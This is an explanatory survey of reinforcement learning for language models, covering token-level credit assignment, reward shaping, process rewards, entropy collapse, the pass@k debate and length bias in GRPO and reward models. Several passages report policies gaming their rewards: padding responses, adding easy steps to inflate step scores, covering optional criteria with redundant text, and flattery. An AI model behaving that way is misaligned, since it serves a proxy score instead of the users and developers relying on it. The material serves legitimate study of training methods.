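Thirteen parameters can't store much mathematics, so the model must already have had most of the ability. Some of the gain may not be mathematical. Elsewhere the paper lists the same untrained model at 88.2% on GSM8K, using another team's baseline, so the lower starting score could partly reflect how the model was prompted or how it formatted its answers. A separate experiment with harder training problems is more convincing, because training 13 parameters raised the average over six maths tests from 40.3% to 50.1%, compared with 55.2% for training all of them. The SFT solutions also weren't the model's own, and Morris and colleagues note that the result might differ if they were.

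A rollout's score can also carry no information, which happens when the policy always solves a problem or always fails it. If the policy solves the problem a quarter of the time, each result carries 0.81 bits. When Chang and colleagues ran their search agent eight times on each candidate question, it failed every time on 15.5% of them and succeeded every time on 31.4%, so nearly half the questions would have taught it nothing.

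### Spreading the score over the response

An obvious way to give each token feedback is to divide the final score among the tokens. Chan and colleagues do this with the reward model's attention weights, numbers that control how much each token contributes to the model's calculation. Their method averages the weights in the last layer and gives each token a matching share of the score. The reward model already computes these weights, so the method adds almost no computation. However, the weights are never negative, so every token's share has the same sign as the total. If an explanation gets a negative score, its clear opening gets a negative share along with the wrong interest rate.

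*SCAR* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint payoff. It removes pieces of the response, rescores what remains, and averages the amount each piece adds to the score across all the orders in which the pieces could be put back.

Suppose a correct sentence about interest scores 1 by itself, a sentence contradicting it scores 0 by itself, and the two together score 0. The correct sentence adds 1 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, so its share is its average contribution, 0.5. The contradiction adds 0 if it comes first and −1 if it comes second, so its share is −0.5. The shares add up to the total score of 0, and the negative share shows that the contradiction lowered the score.

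An exact calculation for $N$ pieces requires scoring $2^N$ combinations. Cao and colleagues use an approximation whose computation grows with $N^2$, and for longer responses they treat phrases or sentences as the pieces.

Both teams used PPO and compared their method with two simpler ones, which were to leave the score at the end or to spread it evenly over the tokens. The table gives the average reward. The attention results are averages during training, and the Shapley results come from test prompts afterwards, so only numbers in the same row are comparable:

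| Task and method | Score at the end | Spread evenly | Spread by the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, attention | 7.21 | 6.60 | 8.32 |
| Summaries, attention | 9.03 | 9.03 | 9.18 |
| Dialogue, attention | 5.78 | 6.44 | 6.55 |
| Film reviews, Shapley | 6.86 | 7.73 | 9.27 |
| Summaries, Shapley | 1.60 | 1.68 | 4.35 |
| Dialogue, Shapley | 6.93 | 6.17 | 7.31 |

On every task, both methods earned higher rewards than training with the single final score, although the attention method's gain on summaries is within the margin of error. A higher reward doesn't always mean a better response, but AI judges also preferred both methods' dialogue responses to plain RLHF's, choosing the attention method's 69.3% of the time and the Shapley method's 56.3% of the time.

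The middle column is a reason for caution, because spreading the score evenly accounts for most of the attention method's gain on dialogue, yet adds no information about which tokens mattered. When Chan and colleagues also made their film-review model write 140 to 160 tokens at a time, training with one final score often collapsed, while every method that spread the score, including the even one, stayed stable. So part of the benefit seems to come from delivering the reward sooner, in a form that PPO can use before its critic is accurate. This benefit isn't consistent, though. When Cao and colleagues reused the earlier code on film reviews and dialogue, the ranking of the two simple methods reversed.

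Scoring individual tokens with Shapley values took so much computing that the method gained less reward per GPU-hour than attention did. When it scored phrases instead, it did better than the other methods for the same GPU time. The method also relies on the reward model to score text with pieces missing, which is unlike anything in the comparisons the model was trained on.

### Moving the reward without moving the goal

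Intermediate rewards can change what the policy is trained to do. If each correct sentence about mortgages earned a bonus of 0.1, the policy could increase its total reward by writing more sentences.

A standard theorem on reward shaping gives a safe way to add them. Choose any function $\Phi$ of the text so far, and add $\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)$ to the reward at each step. Over a whole response, the intermediate terms cancel:

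$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\right]=\Phi(s_{T+1})-\Phi(s_1)$$

If $\Phi$ is zero for every finished response, the total reward changes by $-\Phi(s_1)$. This depends only on the prompt, so every response to that prompt gains or loses the same amount, and the best policy stays the same. Using the critic's predictions from the earlier table as $\Phi$ gives rewards of +0.2, −0.5 and −0.1. They add up to −0.4, which is the final score of 0.2 minus the initial prediction of 0.6.

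Chan and colleagues and Cao and colleagues both appeal to this theorem, but it doesn't directly apply because the shares they assign to tokens depend on the finished response and not only on the text so far. A simpler argument gives the same conclusion. If the shares add up to the original score, every response's total stays the same, and so does every policy's average reward.

That still doesn't guarantee that training will find the best policy, because PPO credits a token only with rewards from that point on. In the Shapley example, the contradiction lowered the total by 1, but half of that loss appears as a smaller share for the first sentence, which came earlier, so the contradiction is penalized by only 0.5. Shaping with a function that depends only on the text so far doesn't have this problem.

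### Finer credit, more noise

In *S2T-RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that assigning credit more finely can make training worse. People judge whole claims and sentences, so a reward model trained on their preferences provides little information about single tokens, and splitting its score that finely can amplify its errors. Their method first divides the score among sentences, then makes limited adjustments within each one. With a nine-billion-parameter model, an AI judge preferred this method's responses 53% of the time and plain RLHF's 36.5% of the time. Versions that adjusted only tokens were more likely to become unstable early in training under aggressive settings.

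The evidence that sentences are the right unit is less clear. In the AI judge's comparisons, the token-only version came closer to matching the full method than the sentence-only version did, but a reward model used as a second judge gave the opposite result.

*SHAPE* (2026) also criticizes adjusting a noisy final reward token by token, and it adjusts credit only within a segment of reasoning. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) limits the damage differently, in training with several rewards at once. Its token weights average 1 over a response, so they change where each reward applies but not its total influence. If the method distributes half of a reward by relevance and half evenly, a token with twice the average relevance gets a weight of 1.5, and an irrelevant one still gets 0.5.

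DPO is another source of token rewards, because the implied reward of a DPO-trained model already splits into one term per token. *ARCA* (2026) describes Reinforced Token Optimization, a method that feeds these terms to PPO. The method inherits the weakness of implied rewards on reworded responses.

### Checking whether a response is on track

All of these methods divide a score that already exists. A process reward model instead scores each step of a solution. People can label the steps, but this takes much more work than judging whole responses. If a program can check the final answer, developers can estimate the labels by stopping after a step and sampling several continuations. For example, if six of eight continuations from step three reach the right answer but only one of eight from step four does, step four is probably a mistake.

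VinePPO, one of the methods in Zhang's survey, uses such continuations during training in place of PPO's critic, and it beat PPO on two sets of maths problems. The amount of computation grows with the number of places checked times the number of continuations from each, so *ProbePO* (2026) checks only a few points in each response. In one example, it used eight continuations per point and gave three segments of a solution credits of +0.34, −0.41 and +0.72. With 32 continuations per point, the credits were +0.41, −0.10 and +0.53. The signs stayed the same, but the middle segment's negative credit shrank by about three-quarters. A change of that size isn't surprising, because a success rate near 50% estimated from eight samples has a standard error of about 18 percentage points.

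Policies can also exploit step scores. If a solution's value is the sum of its steps' scores, a policy can raise it by adding easy, safe steps. According to Zhang, the PURE method instead uses the lowest score among the remaining steps. Steps rated 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.9 are then worth 0.1, and adding easy steps doesn't help. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) spreads each step's reward over its tokens according to their measured influence on it, but any error in the step's score remains. *RAPID* leaves out process rewards, citing DeepSeek's finding that they may not help because it is hard to predict whether an unfinished solution is on the right track.

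### Why a single score often suffices

*Back to Basics* (2024) tested the simplest option, treating the whole response as one action in RLHF. Plain REINFORCE consistently beat PPO, and its leave-one-out version beat PPO and DPO on every dataset and model tested. The paper concludes that modelling partial responses is unnecessary in RLHF.

The experiments that found gains from attention and Shapley values compared those methods only with other ways of running PPO, so their results may not conflict with this. With a poor critic and $\lambda$ below 1, PPO can fail to carry a late reward back to the early tokens. Spreading the reward out can fix this, and so can dropping the critic, since every token then gets the full advantage however far it is from the end. Comparing the two fixes would show how much of the gain comes from knowing which tokens mattered, but neither Chan and colleagues nor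 Cao and colleagues included a method without a critic.

It also helps that a model that has been through SFT already writes mostly sensible text, so relatively few uncertain choices are left to learn from the score. Zhang similarly argues that uniform credit succeeds on reasoning problems because few of the tokens are critical decisions.

Zhang expects training on a single final score to fail for agents, meaning models that work through many rounds of using tools. A chat response in early RLHF had about 500 tokens, but agents in one software-engineering setup averaged 64 rounds and 131,000 tokens. With only a final score, a decisive choice of tool gets the same credit as routine formatting. Zhang cites experiments in which such training failed.

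Rufus-Air is evidence that a single score can work even for long episodes. Its search agent made up to 100 tool calls per episode, and episodes were typically 30,000 to 100,000 tokens long. Every token in an episode got the same advantage, and scores on three search benchmarks rose by 3.0 to 5.4 points. In an earlier stage, training with a reward of 1 or 0 at the end of each task raised the model's score on simulated retail customer service from 74.0% to 83.8%. The team had chosen tasks that the model could already complete some of the time, and each training step used hundreds or thousands of episodes. They didn't try giving tokens in the same episode different amounts of credit, which might have achieved the same gains with fewer episodes.

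## How can a model search among so many possible responses?

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $100{,}000^{500}=10^{2500}$ possible 500-token responses, and training samples practically none of them. Reinforcement learning still works because it starts from a pretrained model, which assigns almost no probability to nearly all of those sequences. The search stays close to what that model would write, which makes the search feasible but also limits what it can find.

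### Pretraining narrows the search

Entropy measures how spread out the policy's next-token probabilities are:

$$H=-\sum_{v}p(v)\log p(v)$$

The sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A policy that assigned equal probability to 100,000 tokens would have an entropy of about 11.5 nats. The exponential of the entropy gives the effective number of choices.

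Suppose a pretrained model's entropy averages 0.5 nats per token. It then has about 1.65 effective choices at each step, and the effective number of 500-token responses is $e^{250}$, or about $10^{109}$. Sampling from the model mostly produces plausible text rather than gibberish.

There are still far too many responses to try them all, but their number matters less than the policy's probability of producing a good one. The mortgage explanation with 30 interchangeable phrasings has a billion good versions, and training needs to find only some of them. If a tenth of the policy's responses are good, a group of 16 rollouts has an 81% chance of containing at least one good response, however many different responses are possible.

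### Training can't reinforce what it never samples

If a type of response has probability $q$, it appears at least once among $G$ rollouts with probability

$$1-(1-q)^G$$

A type of response with a probability of 1% appears in about 15% of groups of 16 responses, while one with a probability of one in a million appears in about one group in 62,500. The reward model might give the rarer type its highest score, but that score has no effect until the policy generates a response of that type.

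Learned rewards have an advantage here over checks that return only 1 or 0. Such a check gives 16 failed attempts at a hard maths problem the same score, but a reward model can score one bad explanation of a mortgage higher than another. The policy can then improve in steps, if the scores for bad explanations are accurate.

### Doubts from machine translation

In *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) questioned whether reinforcement learning taught translation models much. They trained a German-to-English model with REINFORCE, using a reward based on BLEU, a measure of how closely a translation's wording matches a reference translation. The model's BLEU score rose from 30.31 to 30.73. When they gave every translation the same reward, it rose to 30.72.

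A constant reward produces no change on average, but each update still raises the probability of the output the model has just sampled, which was usually likely already. Choshen and colleagues found that the probabilities became more concentrated and suspected that this explained much of the improvement.

They also simulated choosing a single token from a vocabulary of 30,715, starting from a real translation model's probabilities. The best token earned 2 points, the ten initially most likely tokens earned 1, and the rest earned nothing. Within 100,000 updates, the best token became the most likely only if it had started in second place. If it had started below fourth, its probability had hardly risen after a million updates.

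Progress is so slow because the policy gradient scales the push on each token by the token's probability. The average push on a token's raw score is $p(r-J)$, where $p$ is the token's probability, $r$ is its reward and $J$ is the policy's average reward. Suppose a mediocre token has a probability of 0.7 and a reward of 1, the best token has a probability of 0.01 and a reward of 2, and all other tokens have a reward of 0. The average reward is 0.72, so the mediocre token gets a push of 0.196 and the best one only 0.013. The best token therefore falls further behind at first, although it should win eventually.

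Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, replied that the earlier experiment had left the model little to learn. They compared further training on texts like those the model already knew with training on a different collection. The table gives BLEU scores:

| Training | Familiar texts | New texts |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.12 | 20.35 |
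| Constant reward | 34.13 | 20.35 |
| BLEU reward | 34.24 | 22.62 |
| BLEU reward minus its average | 34.40 | 24.53 |
| Five samples per sentence, compared with one another | 34.68 | 27.08 |

On new texts, a meaningful reward clearly mattered. Subtracting the average reward helped because it let training push the model away from bad translations. Sampling at a higher temperature also moved more correct tokens out of the lowest ranks, which Choshen and colleagues had thought nearly impossible. Fine-tuning did better still, at 29.38, but it used the reference translations, while reinforcement learning received only scores. Kiegeland and Kreutzer agreed that all these methods would fail if the model started out random, because no sampled translation would earn any reward.

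### Restricting the choice of tokens

If the number of possible tokens is the problem, a smaller vocabulary should help. In *Reinforcement Learning with Large Action Spaces for Neural Machine Translation*, Yehudai, Choshen and colleagues (2022) cut the output vocabulary from between 17,000 and 31,000 tokens to 1,000. The average gain from reinforcement learning across four language pairs rose from 0.3 to 1.2 BLEU points. But the models with small vocabularies scored lower both before and after reinforcement learning, so part of the larger gain may reflect more room for improvement.

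They got better results by keeping the vocabulary and changing the network's last layer, which turns its internal representation into a score for each token. They filled this layer with representations from BERT, an earlier language model, and then froze the layer. BERT's representations are similar for words with similar uses, so an update that makes "home" more likely also tends to make "house" more likely, and the policy doesn't have to try each word separately.

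In *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing*, Ramamurthy, Sifa and colleagues (2022) instead blocked unlikely tokens during training. Their method, NLPO, adds a mask to PPO. At each step, a recent copy of the policy ranks the tokens, and the mask allows only the smallest set whose combined probability exceeds a threshold, such as 0.9. If "home" has a probability of 0.5, "house" 0.35 and "property" 0.1, the policy can choose only from these three.

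NLPO generally did better than PPO, though not always by much. When the task was to continue film reviews positively, NLPO scored 0.611 for sentiment and PPO scored 0.602. Stricter thresholds of 0.5 and 0.1 lowered NLPO's score to 0.588 and 0.579. The mask can only remove tokens from the search, and if the starting model is poor at the task, the mask may block tokens the policy needs. The models tested were small, with 117 to 220 million parameters. A stronger pretrained model already gives most unsuitable tokens very little probability, so a mask has less to remove.

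A mask, or list of allowed actions, can also steer the search. *VAM* (2026) describes using one to train a language model on chess. If the model chooses a move that isn't on the list, it receives a penalty and the attempt ends, so changing the list between attempts controls which moves the model explores.

### Preparing a model with examples

SFT can make rare responses common enough to reinforce. If it raises the probability of a useful type of response from one in a million to one in ten, that type goes from practically absent to appearing in four out of five groups of 16 responses. This is why the card-game runs by Chu and colleagues failed without SFT. Sun compares this use of demonstrations to training a Go or StarCraft program to copy human games before letting it improve through play.

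However, the model with the best score after SFT isn't always the best one to train further. In *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (February 2026), Zhang, Xu and colleagues fine-tuned models on logic puzzles with several versions of the SFT loss, then gave them all the same reinforcement learning. For a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the version of the loss that produced the highest score after SFT produced the lowest score after reinforcement learning.

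They blame examples that continue in ways the policy never would. SFT may teach the policy to begin a solution like the example's author, but during reinforcement learning the policy has to finish it by itself. Their method, PEAR, gives less weight to a token when the rest of the example is unlikely to come from the policy. In its basic form, the weight is

$$w_t=\prod_{j=t+1}^{T}\frac{\pi_\theta(y_j\mid x,y_{<j})}{\pi_\beta(y_j\mid x,y_{<j})}$$

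where $\pi_\beta$ is the model that wrote the example. If that model gave the rest of a solution a probability of 0.72 and the policy gives it 0.09, the token counts for one-eighth as much. In practice, the method also caps the ratios, because a product over thousands of tokens can become extremely large or small.

The table shows the percentage of puzzles solved after reinforcement learning on a different collection of puzzles from the one in the SFT stage:

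| Model size | No SFT | Ordinary SFT | PEAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 2.8 | 8.4 | 13.1 |
| 1.7 billion | 2.8 | 13.1 | 38.3 |
| 4 billion | 8.0 | 49.5 | 59.8 |
| 8 billion | 15.0 | 53.3 | 61.7 |

Either kind of supervised fine-tuning made a large difference. Part of that difference probably came from the skill of the model that wrote the examples, about 100,000 correct solutions.

SFT isn't always necessary, though. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths without SFT, and its accuracy on the MATH-500 test rose from 71.1% to 84.4%. The pretrained model could already solve most of these problems, so it didn't need SFT to find correct solutions.

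### When the policy stops exploring

Reinforcement learning also narrows the search as training proceeds. It makes successful responses more likely, so the next batch contains fewer alternatives. Researchers call this loss of variety entropy collapse. Eventually the rollouts for each prompt can become so similar that they all get the same score, which leaves GRPO with no score differences to learn from.

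*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a search agent whose entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 training steps. If those figures are in nats per token, the effective number of choices per token fell only from 1.21 to 1.07. But over 500 tokens, that drop would reduce the effective number of responses from about $10^{41}$ to $10^{15}$.

Some loss of entropy is desirable, because a policy should become more certain as it learns what works. *Long-MDR* (2026), a paper on training research agents, therefore treats a continuing fall in entropy as collapse only when the reward has stopped rising. The researchers then resume from a checkpoint before the collapse, with a lower learning rate and a larger entropy bonus, an addition to the objective that rewards spread-out probabilities. They don't use a strong bonus from the start because early training already explores a lot, and extra pressure could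 stop the policy from building on its first successes.

A large vocabulary makes an entropy bonus risky. If the policy is certain of every token, moving 1% of the probability to random tokens adds about 0.17 nats of entropy at each position, but it also puts about five random tokens into a 500-token response.

Sampling at a higher temperature is simpler, but *STARE* (2026) reports that it only delays collapse. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) recommends a high temperature at the start of a response, when many approaches are still open, and a lower one later, when a random choice is more likely to spoil a good answer. Other methods concentrate on the few tokens with high entropy. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) cites evidence that updating only these tokens can make training more efficient, especially in larger models.

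Training algorithms affect entropy too. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that PPO's limit on each update also limits how much entropy can change, and that the versions of this limit in two newer algorithms, DAPO and GSPO, help preserve entropy.

### New abilities or better odds?

If training can reinforce only the responses the model samples, it may never teach the model anything it couldn't already do. Researchers test this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. Suppose a model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 2%, and training raises the first to 90% but lowers the second to zero. Average pass@1 rises from 16% to 45%, while pass@256 falls from almost 100% to 50%.

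Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in maths, programming and questions about images. Models trained with verifiable rewards did better than the original models with one attempt, but the original models caught up and usually overtook them when both had many attempts. On one maths benchmark, an original model with 32 billion parameters scored about 9 points higher than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. By contrast, fine-tuning on a stronger model's reasoning improved results at every number of attempts.

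With so many attempts, a model can get the right answer by luck. Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems it had solved, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25. Lucky guesses are also very unlikely to pass a set of programming tests. Raising the trained model's temperature to match the base model's entropy didn't close the gap, so entropy explained only part of the result.

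*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports similar evidence from 29 problems that a small model answered correctly only after training. The untrained model solved all of them within 64 attempts. But a single random attempt already succeeded 23.5% of the time, so the problems weren't a hard test of whether training creates new abilities. In another experiment, 2,000 further training steps raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%, even when the marking ignored formatting errors.

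"Raising the odds" can also mean more than making the model commit to its favourite answers. Zhang, Lu and colleagues tried sharpening the base model's probabilities without training it, and this brought no consistent gain on AIME, a difficult maths competition. They then let the base model write most of each solution, but substituted the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed. This happened at about 4% of positions:

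| Method | AIME problems solved per attempt |
|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% |
| Base model, starting with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| Same opening, with the base model's own first choice where the models differ | 14.7% |
| Trained model's choice where the models differ | 18.4% |
| Trained model | 19.3% |

The trained model's advantage therefore came mostly from a few decisions, each of which could change everything written afterwards. Starting with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, recovered about a third of the gain. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports a stronger effect, in which setting the first two tokens brought a base model close to its trained version. On the AIME problems, later decisions mattered more.

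With 256 attempts per problem, the mixture solved 67.5% of the problems and the trained model 61.4%. The mixture kept much of the base model's variety, so better accuracy doesn't have to come with the narrowing that Yue and colleagues observed. However, the mixture has to run both models at every step.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that a model can gain new abilities by improving at the simple skills a task combines. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right 60% of the time. It solves the whole problem about once in 27,000 attempts, so even 256 attempts will almost always fail. If training on shorter problems raises the success rate for each step to 95%, the model solves the full problem 36% of the time.

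The dispute is partly about what "already there" means, because a language model gives almost any text some tiny probability. Whether a solution qualifies depends on how many attempts the model is allowed. The number of attempts a solution takes still matters in training, because one that appears once in 27,000 attempts will rarely earn a reward.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, combined SFT and reinforcement learning to reach such solutions. In each of three rounds, they found problems that a model solved rarely or not at all in 256 attempts, fine-tuned it on a stronger model's solutions to about 20 of them, and then ran GRPO. Across five models, average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. Counting each model separately, the models solved 226 of the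 538 test problems they had failed before the training, but failed 38 they had previously solved.

Some of the gain may come from finishing answers properly. One of the five models was built for long mathematical reasoning, but before training it solved at most 3.3% of the AIME problems on the first attempt, which suggests a problem with length or format. The result is also poor evidence that reinforcement learning creates abilities by itself, because it relied on a stronger model's solutions. It better supports the idea that a few examples can bring a problem within reach of the search.

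*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes a similar consensus that reinforcement learning mainly improves selection where the base model already succeeds, but may produce new behaviour near the edge of what the model can do. The experiments here used models of at most 32 billion parameters and much shorter training than leading models receive, so they don't establish a limit for leading models. This question usually matters less for RLHF, because a model that has been through SFT can already write a decent explanation of a mortgage, and training mostly needs to make it do so more reliably.

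## What goes wrong when responses differ in length?

A policy might solve one problem in 100 tokens and fail the next after 10,000. The length of a response affects how strongly training adjusts each token, the score a reward model gives it, and how long the rest of the batch waits for it. Each of these can go wrong separately, and several of these failures make responses keep getting longer.

### Dividing by length

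GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage $\hat A_i$. It averages over the rollout's $L_i$ tokens, then over the $G$ rollouts for the prompt. Leaving out the limit on the size of each update, the direction of change is

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{\hat A_i}{L_i}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)$$

The log-probability of rollout $y_i$ is a sum over its tokens, so each token gets a weight of $\hat A_i/L_i$.

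Suppose two wrong answers, of 100 and 1,000 tokens, both have an advantage of −1. Before the averaging over rollouts, dividing by length gives each token of the short answer a weight of −0.01 and each token of the long one −0.001, so training discourages each token of the long answer only a tenth as much. Among correct answers, the same division favours the short ones, so training pushes the policy towards shorter correct answers and longer wrong ones.

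Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, pointed out that the policy gradient does not divide by response length. Their correction, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), divides by the same constant for every rollout, such as the maximum permitted length. With a limit of 2,000 tokens, every token in both wrong answers gets −0.0005. Dr. GRPO also drops the division by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Liu, Chen and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths problems with each method, and responses grew in both runs as the reward rose. With GRPO, responses kept growing after the rise in reward slowed, while Dr. GRPO made wrong answers on the test problems much shorter.

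DeepSeek's R1-Zero wrote longer and longer responses during training, and many researchers took this as a sign that it was learning to reason. Liu and colleagues argue that the bias may explain some of the growth, as does *RL in Name Only* (2025). *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) found that a small model trained with GRPO's averaging wrote longer responses when it was wrong. That pattern alone doesn't prove a bias, since hard problems tend to need more work and cause more mistakes.

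The bias is older than GRPO. Liu and colleagues found it in all five open-source implementations of PPO they checked, although PPO's published formula doesn't contain it. They suspect it came from pretraining code, where every training text fills the same fixed length and dividing by that length does no harm.

*DAPO* (2025), by researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University, divides by the total number of tokens in the batch instead. If the two wrong answers were the whole batch, each token would get −1/1,100, or about −0.0009. The researchers argued that GRPO learned too little from good long solutions and barely discouraged the gibberish and repetition common in very long ones. Their change raised accuracy on AIME 2024 only from 41% to 42%, but they found that it made training more stable.

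### What the corrections cost

If every token has equal weight, a 1,000-token answer has ten times as much influence as a 100-token one, and its contribution is noisier. In *VL Norm*, He, Luo and colleagues (2025) sampled 128 responses to a maths question and found that the variance of a response's gradient grew roughly in proportion to its length. By their formulas, when one response has 100 tokens and another has 1,000, the noise relative to the size of the update is about 1.7 times as large with Dr. GRPO or DAPO as with GRPO. A separate drawback of GRPO and DAPO is that their divisors grow as responses get longer, so their updates shrink during training.

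He and colleagues' own method weights each rollout by $1/L_i$, then rescales the weights so that they always add up to the same total, which stops the updates from shrinking. When they added it to DAPO on the Countdown number game, training took 375 steps to reach the accuracy that DAPO alone reached in 1,000. They call the method unbiased, but their proof assumes that a response's length is unrelated to the direction of its gradient, which isn't true if wrong answers tend to be longer. At the setting with the least noise, a 1,000-token error still gets a tenth of the weight per token of a 100-token error in the same group, as in GRPO.

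Experiments disagree about which loss makes responses longer. *DAPO* attributes unhealthy growth in response length to GRPO's division by length. Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-Zero*, found the opposite with a 104-billion-parameter model, whose responses grew when every token had equal weight and stayed about the same length when the loss was divided by length. The success rate might explain part of the disagreement. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that dividing by length shortens responses when most are correct and lengthens them when most are wrong. According to the paper, the effect is modest in GRPO but strong in GSPO, where responses tend to keep getting shorter. But responses got longer when Chang and colleagues used GSPO for Rufus-Air's reasoning stage, so the divisor isn't the only influence.

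Tang and colleagues trained a trillion-parameter model with both losses, one after the other. They first gave every token equal weight, because the pretrained model rarely wrote out its reasoning. Then they fine-tuned the pretrained model on the shortest correct solutions from this run, and from then on divided each response's loss by its length.

With agents, what counts as one response isn't always obvious. Training software may split an episode into several samples, for example because converting text back into tokens doesn't always give the original tokens. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) gives an example in which three episodes are split into two, three and one samples. Averaging over samples would give the second episode half the total weight just because of how the software split it. The paper recommends pooling each episode's tokens and then averaging over episodes, which fixes this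 but brings back the division by length.

Chang and colleagues also kept the division by length for Rufus-Air's search agent, although they adopted Dr. GRPO's other change. They didn't want the longest episodes to dominate each update. With a constant divisor, an episode of 100,000 tokens would count more than three times as much as one of 30,000. They tested the change they adopted, but didn't test removing the division by length.

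### Reward models that favour long answers

Responses will also grow if the reward model gives longer ones higher scores. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how much of the gain from early RLHF came from length. They applied PPO to seven-billion-parameter Llama models on general questions, technical questions and conversations. They sorted the responses into bands 20 tokens wide and checked how much the reward had risen within each band. OpenAI models acted as judges for the win rates:

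| | General questions | Technical questions | Conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before and after PPO, in tokens | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over SFT, ordinary PPO | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over SFT, PPO rewarded only for length | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate over SFT, longest of eight SFT responses | 48% | 57% | 52% |

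On general questions, almost all the gain in reward came from longer responses. The technical answers were already close to the length limit before PPO, so they had less room to grow. A reward based only on how close a response came to a target length produced about the same win rates as the learned reward.

The judges may have favoured length too, but that can't be the whole explanation. Picking the longest of eight SFT responses did worse than PPO with the length reward, even though the picked responses were longer on two of the three datasets. Singhal and colleagues suspect the KL penalty made the difference. Repetitive filler is unlikely under the SFT model, so the penalty would have pushed the policy to reach the target length with more descriptive text. These are small, old models, so the percentages are weak evidence about current reward models.

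The labels were only mildly biased towards longer responses. Always choosing the longer one would have matched them 56% to 63% of the time. But optimisation can amplify a mild bias, as it does with flattery.

Attempts to remove the bias toward longer responses had mixed results. Singhal and colleagues balanced the comparisons so that longer responses won no more often than shorter ones. On technical questions, the resulting policy's responses averaged only 148 tokens and beat the ordinary PPO model's 57% of the time. On general questions, balancing left the reward model barely better than chance. Deducting points for length stopped the reward from improving on two of the three datasets.

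### Useful length and padding

A worked example of the monthly payments improves an explanation of a mortgage, while defining "mortgage" three times makes it worse. A fixed penalty per token lowers the score for both additions at the same rate.

In Rufus-Air's reasoning stage, Chang and colleagues penalized responses that were longer than the shortest correct response to the same problem. The penalty grew linearly with the extra length, up to a cap at the maximum length. A problem whose shortest correct solution takes 20,000 tokens therefore allows longer responses without penalty than one whose shortest takes 500.

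In the RLHF stage, no program can identify a correct rollout, so the team instead applied a linear penalty to over-length responses, but only when the reward model's score was positive. That makes sense if the penalty scales the score down, since halving a score of −4 would raise it to −2. But a reward model's zero point is arbitrary, so whether a long response escapes the penalty is partly arbitrary too. The team reports no run without the penalty, so its contribution to the better Arena-Hard scores is unknown.

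A penalty can also interact badly with GRPO's baseline, as *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) points out. Suppose two of eight rollouts are correct, both are 1,000 tokens long, and correct answers lose 0.0002 points per token. Both score 0.8 and the group's average is 0.2, so their advantage is 0.6 instead of the 0.75 they would get without the penalty. Neither is longer than the other, but the wrong answers pay no penalty, so the average reflects only a quarter of it. (Dividing by the standard deviation would cancel this effect here, but not if the two lengths differed.)

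Sometimes the better fix is to stop rewarding padding. For instruction following, Chang and colleagues rewarded a response only if it met every required condition, and the average response length fell from about 5,400 tokens to 3,600. When they added about ten criteria per prompt for optional content, the model wrote long, redundant responses to cover as many of them as possible.

Padding is easiest to detect on problems the model can already solve. Tang and colleagues found that their model's responses kept growing even on questions it answered correctly on the first attempt. Raising the length limit from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens nearly doubled the average response length but barely improved the reward. In *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025), the final answers and the reasoning before them grew together when training included a length penalty, but without one the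 answers became much longer while the reasoning stayed about the same length.

Length can be useful, as it was for Rufus-Air's search agent. During training, the number of episodes with more than 45 tool calls rose from 49 to 133, and their success rate rose from 24% to 43%. Meanwhile, the median length of successful episodes fell from 42,000 tokens to 33,000. A strict limit on tool calls would have prevented the long searches.

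### Why developers rarely discount later rewards

In other kinds of reinforcement learning, developers often multiply a reward by a discount factor $\gamma$, slightly below 1, for every step of delay. Tasks that never end need this because the total reward could otherwise be infinite. A response always ends, and according to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), nearly all training software for language models sets $\gamma$ to 1.

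When the only reward comes at the end, discounting acts as a length penalty. With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.999, a reward of 1 for a correct answer shrinks to about 0.90 after 100 tokens and 0.37 after 1,000. If wrong answers score 0, a 100-token answer that is right 41% of the time then earns slightly more on average than a 1,000-token answer that is always right. If wrong answers score −1, discounting also penalizes long wrong answers less than short ones, which is the fault Liu and colleagues found in GRPO.

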